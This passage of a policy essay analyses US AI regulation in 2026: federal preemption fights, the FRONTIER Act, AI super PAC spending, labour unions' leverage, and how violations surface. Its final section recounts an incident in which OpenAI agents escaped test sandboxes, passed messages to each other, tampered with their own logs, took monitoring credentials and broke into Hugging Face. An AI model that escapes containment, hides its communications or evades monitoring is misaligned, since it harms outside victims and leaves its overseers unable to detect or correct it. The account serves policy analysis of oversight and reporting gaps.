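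On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt laws like Colorado's 2024 act wherever they conflicted with it. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

Meanwhile, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws on how companies develop AI, while leaving states free to regulate its use. In return, large frontier developers would have faced independent audits every six months. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it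 in court to get state measures struck down. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a law that would in several ways be stronger than the state laws:

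| | Duties or powers in the July version |
|---|---|
| All developers above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly independent audit |
| Very large developers: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Also give a licensed outside body continuous access to assess their safeguards |
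| Commerce Secretary | Can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The federal minimum requirements would close a large gap in the state laws, which let companies decide how demanding their frameworks are. The emergency power would go further, because no state agency can order a developer to stop training a dangerous model. But a final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

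In exchange, the July version barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, despite the word "new". States could still have protected minors and regulated companies that use AI.

On 19 November, after her party won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a new summary that replaced this clause with floor preemption. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. But if a state demanded faster reports and weaker audits than the federal law, a court or agency would have to decide whether the state law as a whole was more protective.

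Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not published its full text by the end of November.

Deadlock usually helps companies that oppose regulation, since most bills fail without anyone having to defeat them. In the fight over preemption, however, the industry needs a new federal law, because the state laws stand as long as Congress does nothing. Floor preemption gives developers less reason to accept federal duties, because they would still have to follow stricter state laws.

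### The case for one national rule

The industry has reasonable arguments for a single rule. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, pointed out at a panel on 1 December that some state laws require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or storing the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently, and small businesses may find it cheaper to leave a state than to work out what its law requires. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quoted Schruers as saying that the objective is a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 of them became law.

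These complaints are much weaker against the frontier safety laws. The three state laws are so similar that a company meeting the strictest version of each requirement will largely comply with all three, and they exempt small firms from most duties. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that there was no evidence AI companies could not comply with existing laws.

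Competition with China is a more serious concern. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has described open-source models, many of them Chinese, as only months behind the leading ones. If he is right, the United States could lose its lead under a rule that delayed every American release by several months. But publishing a safety framework doesn't take months, so this is an argument only against slow requirements, whether state or federal.

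Fiefia opposes broad preemption, but he told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. His concession is sensible, since a model trained in California can do as much harm in Ohio. It supports a strong federal law on frontier developers, but not a moratorium that removes state rules before any federal rule exists. Fiefia also objected to freezing state laws for even three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Butler wanted Congress to adopt the strongest protections the states had devised and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

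None of the three panelists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### Postponing the start date

A company that can't stop a rule may still be able to delay it. Suppose Halden releases a model every six months, and a rule requiring human reviewers would cost it $667 million per release. If Halden gets the rule postponed by 16 months, it can release at least two models without the reviewers and save more than $1.3 billion.

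The EU postponed duties in its AI Act that concern "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or as a safety component in certain products. The first of these duties were due on 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier moved them to December 2027 and others to August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026, so frontier developers gained from the postponement mainly where they also sell high-risk systems.

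Delays also give opponents more time to get a law repealed or preempted. Illinois won't require independent audits of frontier developers until 2028, so Congress has all of 2027 to remove the requirement before anyone carries out an audit.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the spending went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Both networks received money from the AI industry.

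Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman gave the same amount, then backed out of a second $25 million donation amid protests from OpenAI employees, NDTV Profit reported. Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, but these totals appear to cover all their political giving, mostly to Republicans, not just gifts to Leading the Future.

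Public First, which wants stricter safeguards, has a network of one nonprofit and three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to one of the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on condition that the money not go towards elections. But a donation that pays a group's other bills frees up money for campaigns, so the condition restricts Anthropic's influence less than it appears to.

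Published totals for the two networks differ because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in primaries | Sledge, 29 October |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle | Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan, 5 November |
| At least $117 million | Both networks' overall spending: more than $63 million by Public First (its own figure) and at least $54 million by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit, after the election |

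The largest total probably includes spending outside congressional races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor. By any of these totals, AI was a medium-sized cause. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million. Leading the Future's $54 million is about half a day of OpenAI's revenue, so developers and their investors could easily spend far more in 2028.

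#### Two expensive races

The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's count of federal records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second.

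His defeat could discourage other state lawmakers from writing AI bills, which may have been the purpose. The cryptocurrency industry used the same method in 2024, building a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not keep an advocate of regulation from winning. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and still lost, which suggests that factors other than spending decided the race.

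Leading the Future's allies had a worse result in South Carolina. Super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, in the final weeks of the campaign. NDTV Profit puts the figure at more than $4.1 million, perhaps because it missed some late spending. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. It is unclear whether the spending hurt Graham, because Republicans lost all over the country that night, including in places where the AI groups had spent nothing.

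#### What the win rates prove

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and would almost certainly have won without its help, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better.

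A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Suppose it backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and eight candidates who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 38 winners from the safe seats and four from the other races, or 42 out of 48, even if its money has no effect. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would need to compare these candidates with similar ones who received none.

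Backing a likely winner can buy access, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First's winners had clearer records on the issue. They include Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law. Both will enter the House in January.

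#### What voters wanted

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from earlier in the year, which found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

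This makes it riskier for a politician to side openly with the industry. But someone who votes against a data center because of noise or electricity prices may not want independent audits of frontier models. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so its results can't separate the two concerns. Democrats' gains also had many other causes, and the poll doesn't measure how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

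The AI groups seem to have noticed the public mood before election day. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group that month, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

It may still work well enough to block a bill. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes there. A bill that got 60 votes would then need either the signature of a president who favors light regulation or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. An opponent of the FRONTIER Act therefore needs to win over only 41 senators or the president.

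## What labour unions want and what they can enforce

AI developers and their investors can outspend almost anyone who wants to regulate them. Labour unions have millions of members who vote, knock on doors for candidates and can stop work. Most unions that take positions on AI are worried about jobs, pay and treatment at work, but in acting on those worries they can also protect a safeguard. Halden's human reviewers are employees, and if they belonged to a union, it would fight their dismissal even if none of its members had thought about catastrophic risk. The same union would have much less reason to care how well Halden guards its model's weights.

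### What the unions ask for

In September 2026 Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called for strict AI safety policies. She said that warnings about rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised $23 million for an academy in which her union trains teachers to use AI. Weingarten demanded regulation despite this funding, but the money may still influence which rules the union works hardest for. The companies also gain from having teachers trained on AI, regardless of her position on safety.

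The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, want a human operator in every heavy vehicle. Teamsters California (2026) described self-driving trucks as a danger to other motorists and an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods. IAM Union (2026), the machinists' union, which also represents ride-share drivers, objected to a bill allowing driverless taxis in Washington, D.C., mainly because drivers would lose jobs and income.

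The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 American unions with nearly 15 million workers. Its president, Liz Shuler, called AI the biggest threat to working people "of our lifetime" in a speech covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a more moderate program of eight priorities, most of which concern employers. The federation wants them to negotiate with unions before introducing AI, tell workers what data they collect, and have a human review automated decisions.

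Some of the priorities would also apply to developers. The AFL-CIO wants AI companies to be liable for harm to workers and the public, with "significant financial penalties". It wants AI systems tested before and during use, and it wants developers to get creators' consent and pay them before training on their work. The document doesn't propose limits on AI capabilities or discuss catastrophic risk.

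The federation also opposes broad federal preemption. Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute argued in April 2026 that workers need federal, state and local governments to protect them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026). This makes unions natural allies of people who want to keep the state laws on frontier developers. But the alliance might not survive a compromise that froze only state laws on AI development. Such a freeze, like the one in the June 2026 draft, would suspend California's SB 53 and leave most workplace laws in force.

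Performers and writers have asked for control over their own work and likenesses. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wants companies to get a performer's consent and pay them before using a digital replica, a computer-made copy of their face or voice. In 2024 the union also went beyond its members' immediate interests and urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's first frontier safety bill.

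Unions abroad have similar priorities. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a model AI law in April 2024 that would bind employers far more than developers. It would make employers consult staff before using AI for high-risk decisions, and it would give workers a right to human review.

The German service union ver.di organized strikes in July 2025 at TikTok's Berlin office, where the company planned to replace about 150 content moderators with AI and outside contractors. Halden has a similar plan to replace its reviewers with a filter. Ver.di demanded severance pay worth three years' salary and an extra 12 months' notice. Such terms make it more expensive to dismiss the moderators, but the company can still do so if it pays.

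| Demand | Effect on workers | Effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators in heavy vehicles | Keeps drivers' jobs | Little; it binds companies that make or run vehicles |
| Human review of dismissals | Protects against unfair decisions | Little; it binds employers that use AI |
| Consent and pay for replicas and training data | Protects creative workers' income | Makes some training data more expensive or unavailable |
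| Liability for AI companies | Compensates people who are harmed | Makes unsafe products more expensive |
| Safety tests for frontier models | No special benefit | Restrains it directly |
| More data-center construction | Creates construction jobs | Helps it get computing power |

### When jobs and safeguards conflict

The last demand in the table comes from construction unions. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance within the AFL-CIO, supports data centers because they employ electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and laborers. Neighbors and environmental groups oppose many of these projects over noise, water and electricity prices. A strict limit on training compute could reduce demand for new data centers, so these unions would have a reason to oppose it.

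The AFL-CIO has to represent both the workers who build data centers and the workers who fear the AI that will run in them. Its AI principles don't mention data centers, perhaps only because they focus on the workplace. But the federation would have trouble campaigning for a compute limit that took work away from its own members.

Safeguards carried out by human workers serve both jobs and safety. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes SB 1246, a law that labor groups, firefighters and other first responders supported. From July 2028, companies running driverless vehicles must have technicians available locally to deal with incidents. The law also regulates where their remote drivers work and what licenses they need. These rules create jobs and make it harder for a stalled car to block an ambulance.

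But a union will also defend human labour even after it stops being the best safeguard. Suppose Halden's reviewers catch 60% of dangerous actions by its agents, and a new automatic monitor catches 90%. The public would be safer with the monitor than with the reviewers, and safest with both. If Halden can afford only one, the reviewers' union will probably fight to keep the reviewers. Regulators should therefore treat a union's warning about a missing safeguard as useful evidence that something has changed, and judge separately whether the change is dangerous.

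### Changing the law: AI and dismissals

California's "No Robo Bosses Act" is the best recent example of a union getting an AI law passed. Senator Jerry McNerney's first version, SB 7, passed both houses in 2025. It covered nearly every employment decision, from hiring to job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. He agreed that automated decisions could hurt workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also disliked a rule that would have stopped employers from relying mainly on customer ratings.

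In February 2026, Shuler and union leaders from several states held a press conference near the state capitol. Some came from states that hold early presidential primaries or want to, and Newsom was widely expected to run in 2028. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California Federation of Labor Unions, warned that members would have little motivation "to walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored the threat to their jobs, according to CalMatters' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026).

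The federation meanwhile sponsored a narrower bill, SB 947. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) compares the June version with the one Newsom had vetoed. McNerney had dropped employers' duties to warn workers before using a system and to notify job applicants, as well as the restriction on customer ratings. Business groups, Uber, Lyft and associations of cities and counties still opposed the bill. They argued that it would burden even small employers using low-risk tools and lead to expensive lawsuits.

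The June version of the bill still covered independent contractors and "deactivation", which is when a platform such as Uber cuts off a driver. The law that Newsom signed on 30 September covers employees, and its main rule applies to discipline and termination. It therefore leaves out gig workers, who may be more exposed to automated dismissal than anyone else.

According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and has two tiers. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use the result without that corroboration, and it must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system.

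If a warehouse's software recommends firing a worker for being slow, a manager who checks the records may discover that the worker's scanner was broken. But the manager can also glance at the data and approve the dismissal in a minute. The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might claim that the software's recommendation was only one of several factors. The June version set a penalty of $500 per violation, which is trivial for a large company, though workers could also sue for damages.

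Newsom signed several other union-backed AI bills that month. California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists laws that keep AI from replacing state university faculty, require public school employees to be human, and give customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes. Another law requires employers to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff. None of these laws requires a developer to test a frontier model or contain its agents.

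### Bargaining with the threat of a strike

A union can also get rules into a contract without persuading a legislature. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, halting much of American film and television production. The resulting contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer or AI text as source material, either of which could have reduced a human writer's credit and pay. It also barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, and required them to disclose when material they gave a writer came from an AI system.

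Writers were well placed to enforce these terms because they handled the material themselves, and the guild could take disputes to arbitration. A studio passing off an AI draft as human work would have been the hardest breach to catch. The contract didn't settle whether AI companies could train their models on members' scripts; the guild only reserved its right to object.

The major studios bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, so one contract bound competitors. That solves the problem Halden faces with its rival, because no studio that signed could undercut another by using AI as a cheaper substitute for writers. Most American unions, by contrast, bargain with one employer at a time. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes sector-wide bargaining and industry boards that set standards, to give workers more say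 over AI.

Dockworkers got stronger terms in a contract that runs until 2030 and bans fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes if they add jobs alongside them. The International Longshoremen's Association had closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, then suspended the strike after employers offered a 62% raise over six years. The two sides left automation for later and settled it in January 2025, a week before the strike could have resumed.

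This is about as close as a union contract comes to a capability limit. The ban is meant to preserve jobs and applies even if an automated terminal would be perfectly safe. It works because a port can't move, ships can't easily go elsewhere, and a union member standing beside a crane can see whether anyone is operating it. A training run has none of these features, since Halden can rent computers in another state and the people who maintain those computers can't see what they are computing.

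American labor law generally forbids a private employer and a union to agree that the employer will stop dealing with another company. This limits what unions at Halden's customers can enforce, since a nurses' union may be unable to bind a private hospital to buy AI only from developers that pass an independent audit. Unions can instead press public agencies to adopt such conditions, and the AFL-CIO wants governments to refuse to buy unsafe AI systems. A purchasing rule would threaten a developer's revenue without requiring anyone to prove a violation in court, but it would only work if government purchases made up a large enough share of that revenue.

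### Making existing safety law bite

The strongest evidence about unions and enforcement comes from workplace safety. An American worker can ask the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to inspect a hazard, and a workers' representative may accompany the inspector. Employees without a union have much the same legal rights, but a union tells its members about these rights, helps protect them from retaliation and can tell the inspector which machines to look at.

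The economist David Weil used OSHA's inspection records to compare enforcement at union and non-union manufacturing plants in *Enforcing OSHA* (1991). OSHA was more likely to inspect union plants, examined them more closely, and imposed higher penalties for violations. Union plants also tend to be larger, which attracts inspectors, but Weil controlled for size. He studied enforcement, so his results don't prove that union plants had fewer accidents.

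In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), the legal scholar Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. After adjusting for other differences between the mines, such as size, she found that unionization was associated with about 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide partly because fatal accidents are rare. Mines don't become unionized at random, so some unmeasured difference might explain part of the gap.

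Morantz also found that union mines reported more injuries overall. If they had been more dangerous, they should also have had more deaths and serious injuries, so a better explanation is that union miners reported minor injuries that other miners didn't. Similarly, if Halden reports 40 escapes by its agents and its rival reports ten, Halden may have weaker containment or more honest reporting. A regulator that punished companies for high counts would encourage them to stop recording escapes.

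A union can negotiate protections beyond those in law, as the United Mine Workers did in their national contract. Under the contract, miners at each site choose a health and safety committee. If the committee finds an imminent danger and recommends removing workers from an area, the company has to remove them, though it can challenge the committee's judgment afterwards. OpenAI's safety advisers, by contrast, can only recommend that the chief executive hold back a model.

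A union of Halden's reviewers could also help detect violations, because its members would know at once if managers cancelled the night shift. If this raised Halden's chance of being fined from one in four to one in two, the fine needed to deter it would halve, from about $2.7 billion to $1.3 billion.

But this would need new law. OSHA protects workers from hazards in their workplace, and an agent that escapes from Halden and attacks a bank doesn't endanger Halden's staff. The state frontier laws don't give employees a right to call in an inspector or accompany one. Such a right would be easy to add, but it would help only if the state had inspectors who understood what they saw.

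### Organizing inside AI companies

Employees who build AI systems are in a better position than most to refuse dangerous work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon found other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge, a company policy that management could change without asking employees.

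Two months later, the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. DeepMind had around 2,000 employees in Britain. The staff objected to the abandoned pledge and to Google's work for the Israeli military. A union contract could have given them a firmer commitment than a pledge, but the law would not have helped them much in winning one. When a British employer refuses to recognize a union, a public body can order it to bargain, but by default only over pay, hours and holidays. British law also protects strikes only if they are mainly about matters such as employment terms, and a dispute over military customers might not qualify.

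American law has a similar gap, because a company must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but generally not over what it sells. The law protects Halden's researchers if they strike for safer working hours, but it is much less clear that it would protect them if they struck because they thought Halden's model endangered the public.

AI workers made their most effective collective threat so far without a union. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. He was back within five days. The episode showed that staff can overpower a board when nearly all of them agree and have another job waiting, and that they may use this power against those meant to oversee the company. Many employees owned shares whose value depended on OpenAI's survival, so they had a financial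 motive as well as loyalty.

A strike would be most useful before or during training. If the few dozen people who know how to run Halden's largest training runs refused to start one, Halden would probably lose weeks or months. It could hire replacements, persuade some of the strikers to return or give the work to AI agents, so the delay would shrink as the company automated more of its research. A strike would do little about a finished model, which can run with a small staff, and nothing about weights that someone has already published or stolen. It also wouldn't stop a rival, unless the rival's employees struck too.

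A small group's refusal can still matter when the company needs those particular people. If Halden's framework required its head of testing to approve every release, her refusal would force managers to overrule her openly or break the framework. A union could help by making it harder to fire her.

### Does union support decide whether AI bills pass?

California is a favorable place to test this claim, because its unions are powerful and Democrats control the legislature. Newsom's decisions on union-backed bills about AI and automation were nevertheless mixed:

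| Bill | Union backers | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (2023), human drivers in autonomous trucks | Teamsters | Vetoed |
| AB 2286 (2024), nearly the same bill | Teamsters | Vetoed |
| SB 1047 (2024), safety testing of frontier models | SAG-AFTRA | Vetoed |
| AB 2602 and AB 1836 (2024), digital replicas | SAG-AFTRA | Signed |
| SB 7 (2025), AI in employment decisions | California Federation of Labor Unions | Vetoed |
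| SB 947 (2026), a narrower version | California Federation of Labor Unions, Teamsters | Signed |
| SB 1246 (2026), driverless vehicles and emergencies | A coalition of labor groups | Signed |

All of these bills passed the legislature, where union support may have helped, but that support wasn't enough to bind the governor. AB 316 passed the Senate 36 to 2 and the Assembly 69 to 4, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Both votes far exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but lawmakers let the veto stand.

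Within two weeks in 2024, Newsom signed both of SAG-AFTRA's bills on digital replicas and vetoed SB 1047, which the union also supported. The replica bills dealt with a specific harm to an identifiable group of workers, and the union was their natural advocate. It was one of many supporters of SB 1047, whose opponents included some of the richest companies in the state.

It is harder to explain why Newsom vetoed SB 7 and then signed SB 947. Gonzalez's threat may have moved him, since a presidential candidate needs volunteers. But McNerney had also removed the parts Newsom had criticized, and if Newsom meant what he wrote in his veto message, he might have signed the new version without any pressure. Either way, the unions had to bring the bill back and give up much of what they had asked for.

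Unions may be better at blocking bills than at passing them. Teamsters Local 639's *DC Teamsters, Labor Coalition Demand City Council Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (2026) claims that bills to legalize driverless cars had failed in every state that considered one that year, and names seven such states. This is limited evidence of union influence, because most bills fail. If driverless-car bills passed at the same rate as state AI bills did in 2025, just under 12%, there would be about a 42% chance of all seven failing even if the Teamsters had no effect.

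A regulator can also undo what a union won when it blocked a bill. California had long banned autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,001 pounds. In April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the ban, requiring companies to test with a safety driver and complete 500,000 miles at each stage of certification. The Teamsters sued in August, arguing that the department skipped an economic study required for rules with effects above $50 million a year. Their lawyer put the first-year cost at more than $280 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters’ lawsuit says* (2026). William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, replied that the department had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation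 but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) called the union's new approach obstructionist.

The lawsuit is about procedure, so even a victory might only require the department to do the study before adopting the same rules again. The Teamsters may get more from the next governor. They say Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised during his campaign to reverse the truck rules. But he owes the unions less than his predecessors did. Only the Laborers' union backed him from the start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Early endorsements leave labor in unusual position at start of Becerra era* (2026). The Laborers, whom he owes most, work in construction and so have little reason to want fewer data centers.

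In November, the same department barred Waymo's driverless taxis from California's freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones, as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported. Construction workers were among the people at risk, but the department didn't need a new union-backed law to protect them because it already had the authority to restrict a company's operations, and the cars' errors had happened in public.

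## How violations come to light

A frontier model in testing runs on its developer's own computers, and the developer keeps the records, so its mistakes are harder for outsiders to see than those Waymo's taxis made on public freeways. An official who wants to know whether Halden cancelled its reviewers' night shift has to find out from Halden, someone who works there, an outsider it lets in, or somebody its agents have harmed.

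| Source | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | What the company promised | The company writes it and can leave it vague |
| Incident report | That something specific went wrong | The company has to notice, and the law has to count the incident |
| Outside audit | Whether the company does what it promised | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Embedded evaluator | How the company trains and monitors models day to day | The company decides what the evaluator can see |
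| Whistleblower | What managers knew and decided | Speaking up can cost a job |
| Outside victim | That harm has happened | It is too late to prevent the harm, and the victim may not know who caused it |

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack.

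OpenAI had its first chance to notice the problem in late May, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet from test environments meant to block access and leaving messages for each other on an internal file service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the file service. Security staff rebuilt it and closed the holes they knew about, but the people leading that response did not know the agents had been using the service to exchange messages. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had escaped the test environments again.

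The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI began a full investigation only after an alert on 19 July. It learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI took responsibility publicly on 21 July.

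A developer does not always know what its own models have done. OpenAI had the records, but for weeks nobody put them together. The agents had also made the records less trustworthy by tampering with logs of their own actions and obtaining credentials for the monitoring tool that later raised the alert. A regulator with full access to OpenAI's logs in June might have missed the problem too.

Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. METR called this access an excellent precedent. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the missed warnings of May and June, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew before the attack.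 Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. State officials can demand such material by subpoena, and some have begun to do so.

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with security staff who understood AI. A small clinic might not have noticed the intrusion, and even Hugging Face couldn't have traced what happened inside OpenAI.

### What the reporting laws missed

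OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the break-in to California, since nobody was hurt and SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers deception in a test designed to provoke it, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skill and nobody had asked the agents to falsify their logs. But a prosecutor would also have to prove that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, so OpenAI would have a decent defense.

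Even when an incident counts under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers it. A company that barely monitors its agents will discover few incidents and so have few to report. The reporting requirement therefore works poorly unless developers are also required to monitor for incidents. OpenAI's August proposal to California would help close this gap, among others.

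European law has a different gap. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, but the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part, so the Commission could perhaps have argued that the duty applied through that model. It would be simpler to base the duty on what a model does, whether or not it is on the market.

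The lack of disclosures from other developers is weak evidence that their agents stayed contained. When KQED reported on the incident in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards, The Next Web reported. Outside testers can provide some of the missing information. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

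Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Such records could teach criminals how to break in, so it would be safer to give the records to a regulator first and publish an edited version later.

### One clause, two readings

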